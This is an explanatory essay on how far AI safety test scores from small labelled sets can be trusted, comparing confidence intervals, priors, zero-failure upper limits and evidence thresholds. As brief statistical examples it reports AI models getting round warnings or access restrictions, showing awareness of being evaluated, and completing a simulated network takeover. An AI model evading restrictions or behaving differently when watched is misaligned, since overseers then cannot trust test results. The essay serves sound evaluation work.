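# How far AI safety scores from very small labelled sets can be trusted

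## What does a score from a small labelled set estimate?

Developers test AI systems for unsafe behaviour before and after release. A tester runs the system on a set of cases and decides whether each outcome counts as a failure. A failure might be an answer that contains dangerous instructions, or an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) deleting files without permission. A case can be a prompt, a task or one complete run of a long task. The score is the share of cases that end in failure. A labelled set is a set of cases whose correct verdicts are known, usually from human experts.

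Many safety tests contain a few dozen cases or fewer, whereas test sets for common abilities such as school science often contain hundreds or thousands of questions. For example, a tester might write 20 prompts, each asking for help with a crime under some pretext, and collect one answer to each from a chatbot. If an expert marks one of the answers as a failure, the tester reports a failure rate of 5%.

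### What the 5% refers to

The figure is indisputable as a summary of what happened. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a descriptive statement and distinguish it from an inferential claim, which extends the result to cases outside the test. They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Nobody doubts the two numbers, but a doctor wants to know about future patients. The survival rate among those future patients is the estimand, the exact quantity the researcher wants to estimate, and the observed 65% is an estimate of it.

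The chatbot's 5% score could estimate at least three things. The narrowest is its failure rate on these 20 prompts only. If the chatbot always gave the same answer to the same prompt, and the expert made no mistakes, the 5% would be exactly right and would need no error bar. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a second pass through the same prompts might produce no failures, or three. In that case, the 5% estimates the average failure rate over endless passes through those prompts.

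A score can also estimate how a model would perform on all prompts of the same kind, including those the tester could just as well have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its framework on this reading, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the broader universe of similar ones. Each needs its own interval, and the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

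The broadest quantity a score might estimate is the failure rate in real use, which is often the one the public cares about. A test score can be very far from that rate. In one test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Astra faced a warning or an access restriction and looked for a way round it in 19% of runs. In a simulation built from 54,218 past coding tasks of OpenAI's own staff, an automatic monitor flagged 34 Astra runs, or 0.063%, for serious misbehaviour. The first test counts mostly minor misbehaviour and the second counts serious misbehaviour, so neither figure can be used to correct the other. Even the 0.063% comes from OpenAI's internal work, and OpenAI cautions against using it as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ.

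A failure rate is the true probability that a system fails on a case from some population, so it has no definite value until somebody states the population. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of those messages badly. Counting only these failures, its failure rate is 5 in 100 for those messages and 5 in a million for all messages.

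### From a count to an error bar

For most of what follows, the estimand is the middle one: all prompts of the same kind. Statisticians call a single case with two possible outcomes a Bernoulli trial. If the tester draws n cases independently from a population in which the system fails at rate p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k cases fail. (Cases that resemble one another break the independence assumption, a problem for a later section.) For 20 cases the formula gives these probabilities, calculated here for three possible true rates:

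| True failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 18.9% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 3.9% | 13.7% | 22.9% | 59.5% |

The column for one failure shows that chatbots with failure rates of 1% and 15% would produce the tester's result almost equally often.

The standard error measures this spread as the typical distance between an estimate and its expected value over repeated samples. For a share, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the sample size. With p̂ = 0.05 and n = 20, the standard error is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, which is about as large as the score itself.

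A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, which for the chatbot gives −4.6% to 14.6%. A failure rate can't be negative, a sign that this formula is meant for larger samples. The next section covers better formulas. The "95%" describes the procedure and doesn't directly describe this one interval. If many testers each drew a fresh set of cases and computed an interval the same way, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

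Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true rate, and it can fall well below the stated level. For a true rate of 5% and sets of 20 cases, direct calculation from the binomial probabilities gives the simple formula a coverage of about 64%. Most of the shortfall comes from sets with no failures, for which the formula returns an interval of zero width at 0%.

A credible interval gives a range that probably contains the true rate, which is what most readers want to know. The tester starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it on the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the updated belief after f failures and s passes follows a Beta(1 + f, 1 + s) distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions. One failure and 19 passes give Beta(2, 20), whose central 95% runs from 1.2% to 23.8%. If the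 prior was reasonable, the tester can say that the true rate lies in that range with 95% probability. The choice of prior affects the result when there are only 20 cases, so a tester who began with strong grounds for expecting rare failures would get a lower range. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals.

### Where the variation comes from

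A repeat of the chatbot test could give a different score because the tester drew other prompts, the chatbot answered the same prompts differently, or another expert judged the answers differently. We cannot tell from the standard error above how much each contributed.

Miller separates the first two. He writes the score on a case as its long-run average plus a random deviation, and shows that the variance of the overall score on n cases is (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n. Var(x) measures how much the long-run averages differ from case to case, and E[σ²] is the average variance within a single case. Take, for example, two imaginary chatbots that both fail 5% of the time. Chatbot A always fails on one prompt in 20 and never on the rest, so all of its variance is between prompts. Chatbot B has a 5% chance of failing each time it is given any prompt, so all of its variance is within prompts.

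One pass through 20 random prompts of this kind cannot distinguish A from B, and the standard error is 4.9 points for both. If the tester runs each prompt ten times, the standard error for B drops to 1.5 points, because the 200 answers are 200 independent chances to fail. For A it stays at 4.9, because the repeats return the same 20 verdicts. Real systems fall between the two. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, six runs per question remove five ninths of the variance, and no number of reruns can remove more than two thirds. Reducing the remaining variance requires new questions.

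NIST finds that the simple standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The formula includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts. That uncertainty doesn't exist for a tester who cares only about the 20 prompts in hand, and the correct error bar for chatbot A on those prompts has zero width.

Labels are the remaining source. With only one failure in the set, the score moves to 0% or 10% if a second expert disagrees about a single answer. Such disagreement is common. When OpenAI had clinicians judge chatbot responses to people in mental distress, they agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases.

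Automatic labels also depend on how the evaluator is chosen and configured. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight harmfulness evaluators on the same model outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff could change the measured rate of successful attacks. In one comparison, it also changed which model appeared more robust. Because the outputs were identical, neither the sampling of cases nor the models' randomness can explain these differences. The experiment used only two models and English prompts from one dataset, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is.

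### Bias, which no error bar shows

Repeating the test often enough would average out the variation discussed so far, but not bias, which is a gap between what the test measures on average and the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues regard bias as the more serious problem in comparisons of attack success rates.

The most common cause is an unrepresentative set of cases. If the tester chose the 20 prompts because similar ones had fooled earlier chatbots, the score estimates the failure rate on such difficult prompts. Expanding the set to 2,000 equally difficult prompts would shrink the standard error from 4.9 points to about 0.5, but the narrower interval would still be for that rate, which has little to do with everyday use.

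OpenAI assembled the Production Benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gives the same warning about its 2025 mental-health tests. In those tests, an automatic grader scored the updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant with the desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The remaining 8% is not an estimate of how often such conversations go wrong in ChatGPT.

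Bias can also make a system look better than it is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes the empirical error, which is the average over the test data, from the expected error on unseen data. It lists conditions for inferring one from the other, including that the evaluation data must be independent of the model. A developer who trains a model on the test cases violates this condition, and the score will then overstate how well the model behaves on new cases.

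A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, even though one of its experiments had 10,000 runs.

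Labels can add bias as well as noise. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true criterion for a failure, which an ideal expert would apply, from the judge that the tester uses. Disagreement between the two behaves like noise if it goes in both directions, but a judge that errs mostly in one direction biases the score. For example, a judge that wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as failures will report, on average, a 5% failure rate for a chatbot that never fails.

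### Why safety sets stay small

More cases would at least reduce the variation, but the most obvious obstacle is the cost of expert labels. The clearest estimate of that cost comes from outside AI safety. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a dataset for testing whether models understand contracts. Law students labelled 510 documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the work, at an estimated cost of about $2 million, or roughly $3,900 per document.

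Safety tests need comparable expertise. TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can repair faulty laboratory procedures and so might help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) reports that scientists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used themselves. After independent review, the set contained 52 procedures with three questions each.

Some labelled sets are small because suitable cases are rare. The same card describes OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test of whether a model could speed up AI research. It consists of 20 real problems that each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. Solving these problems is a warning sign, and each one solved adds 5 percentage points to the score, as in the chatbot example. The best score in the card is 8.33%, which cannot come from a single attempt at all 20 problems because that would give a multiple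 of 5%.

Long tasks are slow to run even when the cases already exist. In MLE-bench, an agent works on data-science competitions. It gets 24 hours per competition, and up to 100 hours in some experiments, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 30 of the 75 competitions. It also ran 10 of the 20 papers in PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces a published AI paper from scratch.

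Failures are also rare in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a reviewer reading messages at random would need to read about 10,000 to find one, and most of those messages presumably received an acceptable answer. In the Astra simulation, the monitor flagged about one task in 1,600 as serious, so a random set of 20 tasks would include a flagged one about 1.2% of the time. Testers therefore look for or write cases in which failure is likely. A small set of these cases can show that a system can fail, but the score no longer estimates how often it fails in use.

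## How wide should the error bar be with only tens of cases?

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to do so.

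A case here is one run, and the unwanted outcome is a completed attack. All ten runs had the same target and the same limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The runs therefore estimate the chance that this model completes this attack within that limit. An error bar on them can't cover other networks. AISI gives no confidence interval for the 3 in 10, and the width of a reasonable one depends on the formula.

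### The textbook interval

When there are many cases, the binomial distribution looks like a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. So if p is the true rate, the quantity

(p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of tests. The tester doesn't know p, so the textbook method replaces it with the observed share p̂ inside the square root. Rearranging gives the simple interval from the previous section, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which statisticians call the Wald interval.

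For 3 completed attacks in 10 runs, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%. The lower end is hard to believe, because if the true rate were 1.6%, three or more completed attacks in ten runs would happen about once in 2,200 such tests. The formula includes 1.6% because it uses the standard error for a rate of 30%, whereas the standard error at 1.6% is only about 4 points.

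This substitution distorts the interval most when the observed share is near 0 or 1. It pushed the chatbot's interval in the previous section below zero, and it gives an interval of zero width for a test with no failures, a case covered in a later section. In any set of 14 or more cases, the interval extends below zero whenever the count is one, two or three.

Both faults occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-question test from the software company LangChain, in which a model has to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the textbook intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range. The same happened with a set of 15 competition mathematics problems.

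### Three replacements

In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed leaving p in the square root and solving for it. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that p. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the limits. With k unwanted outcomes in n cases and z = 1.96, they are:

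(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

For 3 unwanted outcomes in 10 cases, the 95% Wilson interval is 10.8% to 60.3%. The lower limit is easy to check: at a true rate of 10.8%, the standard error is 9.8 points, and the observed 30% is 1.96 standard errors higher. The interval's midpoint is 35.6% because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half, as if the tester had added about two cases of each outcome. The Agresti-Coull method is a version simple enough to work out by hand. It adds two unwanted and two harmless outcomes to the real data, then applies the textbook formula. This turns 3 in 10 into 5 in 14 and gives an interval of 11% to 61%.

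The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal distribution altogether. Its lower limit is the rate at which k or more unwanted outcomes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability:

- lower limit: the p that solves Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.025, summed over j from k to n
- upper limit: the p that solves the same equation, summed over j from 0 to k

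For 3 in 10, the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate. Its coverage is usually higher than 95% because counts are whole numbers.

The last method is the credible interval from the previous section, with its uniform prior. For 3 in 10, the updated belief is Beta(4, 8), whose central 95% runs from 10.9% to 61.0%.

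The Beta interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval are closely related, although they are derived differently. Thulin (2013) shows in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the lower Clopper-Pearson limit equals the lower limit of the uniform-prior Beta interval if the tester discards one unwanted outcome, which here turns 3 in 10 into 2 in 9. The upper limit equals the Beta interval's upper limit if the tester instead discards one harmless outcome, which leaves 3 in 9.

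The table below also applies the four methods to the chatbot from the previous section, which failed on 1 prompt in 20.

| Method | 3 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.6% to 58.4% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 10.8% to 60.3% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.7% to 65.2% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 10.9% to 61.0% | 1.2% to 23.8% |

For Mythos Preview, the choice of formula makes little practical difference. By any of the last three, the model's success rate on this attack could be as low as one in ten or as high as six in ten. Only more runs would narrow that range. If the true rate is 30%, an interval 20 points wide takes about 80 to 90 runs, depending on the method, and each run uses up to 100 million tokens. The formula matters more for the chatbot, where the textbook upper limit is 14.6% and the other three are all above 23%.

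### Coverage in simulated tests

We can't check whether an interval from a real test contains the true rate, because nobody knows the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated tests. They drew 100 true rates at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), making 80,000 datasets in all. They then computed intervals by each method and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Repeating the experiment five times with different random seeds changed coverage by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

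With 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with smaller sets they contained it less often. Under the same assumption about true rates, direct calculation shows that with 10 cases they would contain it about 77% of the time on average.

The bootstrap did poorly too. This popular method draws new sets of n cases from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws, but redrawing can't supply outcomes the original set lacks. If all 20 answers were harmless, every redrawn set will be too, and the interval again has no width. If the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 cases, the bootstrap with a very large number of redraws gives 0% to 60%, even though the three completed attacks mean the rate can't be 0%.

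The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% coverage at all four sample sizes. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than it needed to be, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta.

The experiment's design guaranteed part of this result. A 95% credible interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% when the true rates come from its prior. The main experiment drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Beta interval assumes, so the Beta interval was almost certain to do well, an advantage the Wilson interval didn't have.

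In a harder test in the paper's appendix, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from narrower distributions, centred on about 17%, 50% and 83%. The Beta intervals were too wide in small sets, and the problem faded as cases were added. They also tried fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with much the same results. If success means a harmless answer, the 95% rate corresponds to a failure rate of 5%, the lowest fixed failure rate in the experiments.

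### Rare failures

Safety testers often care about failure rates well below 5%. In the main experiment, only about one simulated rate in a hundred would fall below 1%, so performance there barely affects the average. The table below gives the coverage of intervals with a stated level of 95% at two low failure rates, calculated directly from the binomial probabilities.

| True failure rate | Cases | Normal | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
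|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 96% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 91% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 30 | 78% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 5% | 100 | 88% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The direction of the misses matters as much as their number. In the row for 1% and 100 cases, the textbook interval misses mainly in the 37% of tests that show no failures, so someone who relied on it would think the system safer than it is. The Wilson and Beta intervals miss only when there are three or more failures, in which case the whole interval lies slightly above 1% and the system looks worse than it is. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes the same lopsidedness, finding that the one-sided coverage of Wilson's method is a little conservative at small rates and too low at rates near 1.

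Wilson's method also has low coverage at some very low true rates. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) puts the lowest coverage at a true rate of about 0.18 divided by the number of cases, or 0.18% with 100 cases. Coverage there drops to about 84%, because a single failure pushes the lower limit above the true rate.

They also found that the textbook interval's coverage jumps unpredictably. With 100 cases, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Adding cases can even lower coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs slowly to 94.5% with 591 cases, then falls to 79.2% with 592. This happens because counts are whole numbers. When a test has exactly one failure, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 cases and just below it with 592. Such tests are 15% of the total, and with 592 cases all their intervals miss the true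 rate.

Textbooks usually warn readers to use the formula only if the expected numbers of failures and non-failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that this isn't enough. Even in very large sets that meet the threshold of 5, coverage can be as low as 87.5%.

An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. As its subtitle puts it, *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) is about judging the margin of error relative to the size of the proportion. A margin of 2 percentage points is small for a rate of 30%, but it is twice the rate itself when the rate is 1%. By the usual large-sample formula, a tester who wants a margin of half the true rate needs about 36 cases at 30% and about 1,500 at 1%.

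### The case for the normal approximation

Miller, however, recommends the textbook interval for language model tests in general. He relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the individual scores, provided their variance is finite. One simple formula therefore covers pass-or-fail results, partial credit and averages over repeated answers. It also extends easily to related questions and to comparisons between models. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases.

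The generality is a real advantage. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and none of the three replacement formulas applies to an average like that, since they all need yes-or-no outcomes. Miller's formula needs only the spread of the ten step counts. (AISI's chart instead shades the range from the worst run to the best. That range can only grow as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval tends to shrink.)

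But Miller assumes a large number of questions, and he suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the approximation works when its assumptions hold. They reply that nobody can say in advance how many cases are enough, and that the alternatives are about as easy to compute and do no worse in large sets. I think they are clearly right for a single pass-or-fail score.

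The textbook interval is unreliable even with 1,000 questions if failures are rare enough. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, its coverage is about 63%, the same as with 100 cases at 1%. Both tests have one expected failure, and coverage depends far more on that number than on the size of the set.

### Which prior?

The Beta interval needs a prior, and critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice is arbitrary. Bowyer and colleagues respond by using a uniform prior, which is meant to let the test results alone determine the error bar. They accept that a more specific prior could give narrower intervals, but only if it is right, and testers rarely have reliable information to base one on.

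However, the uniform prior treats a failure rate above 50% as being as likely as one below, which few people would believe about a modern chatbot and a simple harmful request. After 1 failure in 20 cases, the mean of the updated belief is 2/22, or 9.1%, almost twice the observed 5%. The usual alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Brown and colleagues' tables give Jeffreys limits of 0.5% and 21.1% for 1 in 20, and 9.3% and 60.6% for 3 in 10. These are within 3 percentage points of the uniform-prior limits, so the choice between the two standard priors makes little practical difference here.

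A strong prior can change the interval substantially. Suppose a developer has tested earlier versions of the chatbot, expects a failure rate of about 1%, and so uses a Beta(1, 99) prior, which carries roughly the weight of 100 earlier cases with one failure. After 1 failure in 20 new cases, the 95% interval is 0.2% to 4.6%, compared with 1.2% to 23.8% under a uniform prior. After 3 failures in 20, the strong prior gives 0.9% to 7.2%, which excludes the observed 15%. The narrow interval is a fair use of past evidence if the new version is like the old ones, but if an update has broken something, the prior hides the change the test was supposed to detect. A reader who sees only the final interval can't tell which has happened, so a developer who uses a strong prior should also publish the uniform-prior interval.

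### Exact or approximate?

Statisticians also disagree about whether a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, or 95% of the time on average across rates. Clopper-Pearson intervals meet the stricter standard. Wilson, Beta and Jeffreys intervals are designed for the average, and their coverage can drop below 95% at particular rates. For sets of 250 cases and true rates between 1% and 99%, Thulin puts the lowest coverage at about 93% for Wilson and 88% for Jeffreys.

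Meeting the stricter standard makes the interval wider. Thulin shows that the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval is wider than the approximate ones by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate. That is around 10 points with 10 cases and 1 point with 100. A tester who wants an interval of width d needs roughly 2/d more cases with the exact method than with the Jeffreys method. For a 5-point interval at a true rate of 5%, Thulin gives 329 cases for the exact method, about 40 more than for Jeffreys.

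Brown and colleagues call the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for sets of up to 40 cases. Particle physicists face the same problem when they estimate how often a detector registers a particle. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) similarly recommends Wilson as a good general choice and Clopper-Pearson only when being conservative is essential.

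Failure rates close to 0 matter in AI safety, because developers hope to achieve them and outsiders want to know whether they have. It is therefore a poor defence of average coverage to say that the worst shortfalls tend to occur at rates close to 0 or 1, which are often of little interest in other fields. A better argument is that an exact interval's guarantee holds only if the data follow a binomial distribution. Thulin points out that the guarantee is valuable because the binomial is often a true description of the data and not merely an approximation. But the cases in an AI test may resemble one another, and if the binomial is then only roughly right, there is less reason to accept a wider interval for the sake of exactness.

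*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) offers one compromise, which is to shrink the Clopper-Pearson interval until its average coverage, weighted by a prior, is 95%. For rates believed to be near 0 or 1, the adjusted intervals were shorter than the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals and had better coverage. But coverage may be bad if the true rate is far from what the tester expected.

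For a routine table of scores, the Wilson interval is a sensible default because it needs no prior and can be computed in one spreadsheet cell. Clopper-Pearson is better for certifying that a failure rate is below some limit, because a false reassurance then does more harm than an interval that is a little too wide. Certification also needs only an upper limit, so the tester can put the whole 5% risk of error at that end. This lowers the exact upper limit for the chatbot with 1 failure in 20 from 24.9% to 21.6%. Thulin finds that the penalty for using an exact method is only about half as large for one-sided limits as for two-sided intervals. He leaves the one-sided Wilson limit out of his comparison because it performs very poorly.

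## What does a test with no observed failures show?

If the chatbot from the first section had answered all 20 prompts safely, the textbook interval would be useless, but the one-sided exact limit would still work. When there are no failures, that limit reduces to a short formula.

### The upper limit and the rule of three

A system that fails at rate p passes a single case with probability 1 − p. If the tester draws n cases independently, the system passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

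(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures, so the tester rules those rates out. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is close to 3/n.

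This shortcut is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons reading reports of zero complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. With fewer patients, the rule sets the upper limit on the complication rate too high.

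| Clean cases | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Failures still permitted in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | about 139,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | about 5,700 |

The last column holds only if real use resembles the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares 9,089 real user queries with the prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, and in a similar test set. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Deliberate attacks may look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

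Using the upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate causes problems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may mix methods when they compare options. For example, a tester might use the rule of three for tests with no failures and the observed share for all others. A system with no failures in 300 cases would then get a failure rate of 1%, higher than the 0.33% for a system with one failure in 300. The paper also points out that pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose a developer tests ten equally common kinds of request with 300 cases each, and every case passes. Averaging the ten limits gives about 1% for the overall failure rate, but the 3,000 cases together support a limit of 0.1%.

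A tester can also use the formula to plan a test. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers programs that learn to act by trial and error, says that about 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, it takes 59. The paper also suggests adding runs only while certification still looks possible, which saves effort but gives a bad system extra chances to pass. For example, a tester might certify a system if its first 45 runs are all clean or, if exactly one fails, add 32 more and certify if all of those are clean. No failures in 45 runs and one failure in 77 each meet the 90% standard when taken alone. Under the combined rule, however, a system that fails 5% of the time passes in 14.5% of tests instead of the intended 10%.

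### How often an unsafe system passes

The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the probability of false certification, in which a system with an unacceptable failure rate shows no failures in the test. Kaur calculates this probability for a range of test sizes. The eight public test suites she reviews have between 250 and 2,100 cases.

| True failure rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
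|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts will show no failures 59% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly certifying a system below 5%, a test needs 299 cases if the true failure rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 cases, but none has 2,995.

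The 59% is the probability of a clean test if the failure rate is 0.1%. It is not the probability that the failure rate is 0.1% after a clean test, which depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur approaches that second quantity by comparing the hypothesis that the system fails at an elevated rate, p₁, with the hypothesis that it fails at an acceptable rate, p₀. She sets p₀ at half of p₁ because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size.

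Take an elevated rate of 0.1%, an acceptable rate of 0.05% and a test of 520 prompts. The test comes back clean with probability 59% under the first hypothesis and 77% under the second. The ratio of the two is the likelihood ratio:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ = 0.77

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 43.5%, a small change for 520 answers without a failure. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 6.8%.

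A test with exactly one failure has a likelihood ratio of its own. Its probability at rate p is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is:

Λ₁ = (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 1.54, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. At these rates, one failure changes the tester's belief more than a test with no failures does.

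Kaur then finds the rate at which the two results carry equal evidence. Write r for p₀/p₁, here one half. At low rates, the logarithm of Λ₀ is about −n × p₁ × (1 − r), and the logarithm of Λ₁ is the same quantity plus ln(1/r). They are equal in size and opposite in sign when:

p₁ = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

For a test of 520 prompts, this crossing rate is 0.133%, or about 1 in 750. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the true failure rate is below the crossing rate, and weaker evidence if it is above. A test ten times as large has a crossing rate one tenth as high.

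Kaur uses this result against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. She calculates that, at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. A system that fails 1% of the time would produce 5.2 failures on average in 520 prompts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would produce 2.6. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, and it cuts the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 13%. Kaur notes that a single failure favours the safer hypothesis whenever the elevated rate is above twice the crossing rate. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the elevated rate only when that rate lies between 0.133% and 0.267%.

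### How much evidence is enough?

The evidence required depends on what the two possible mistakes would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice if the odds of the elevated rate, after the test, are no higher than 1/L. The odds after the test are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀, so the developer needs a clean test with

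Λ₀ ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or less. The last row of the table gives the number of cases needed to meet that standard, and the other rows give the numbers for weaker standards. Kaur calculated all the numbers with the acceptable failure rate set at half the elevated rate.

| What a clean test should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
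|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

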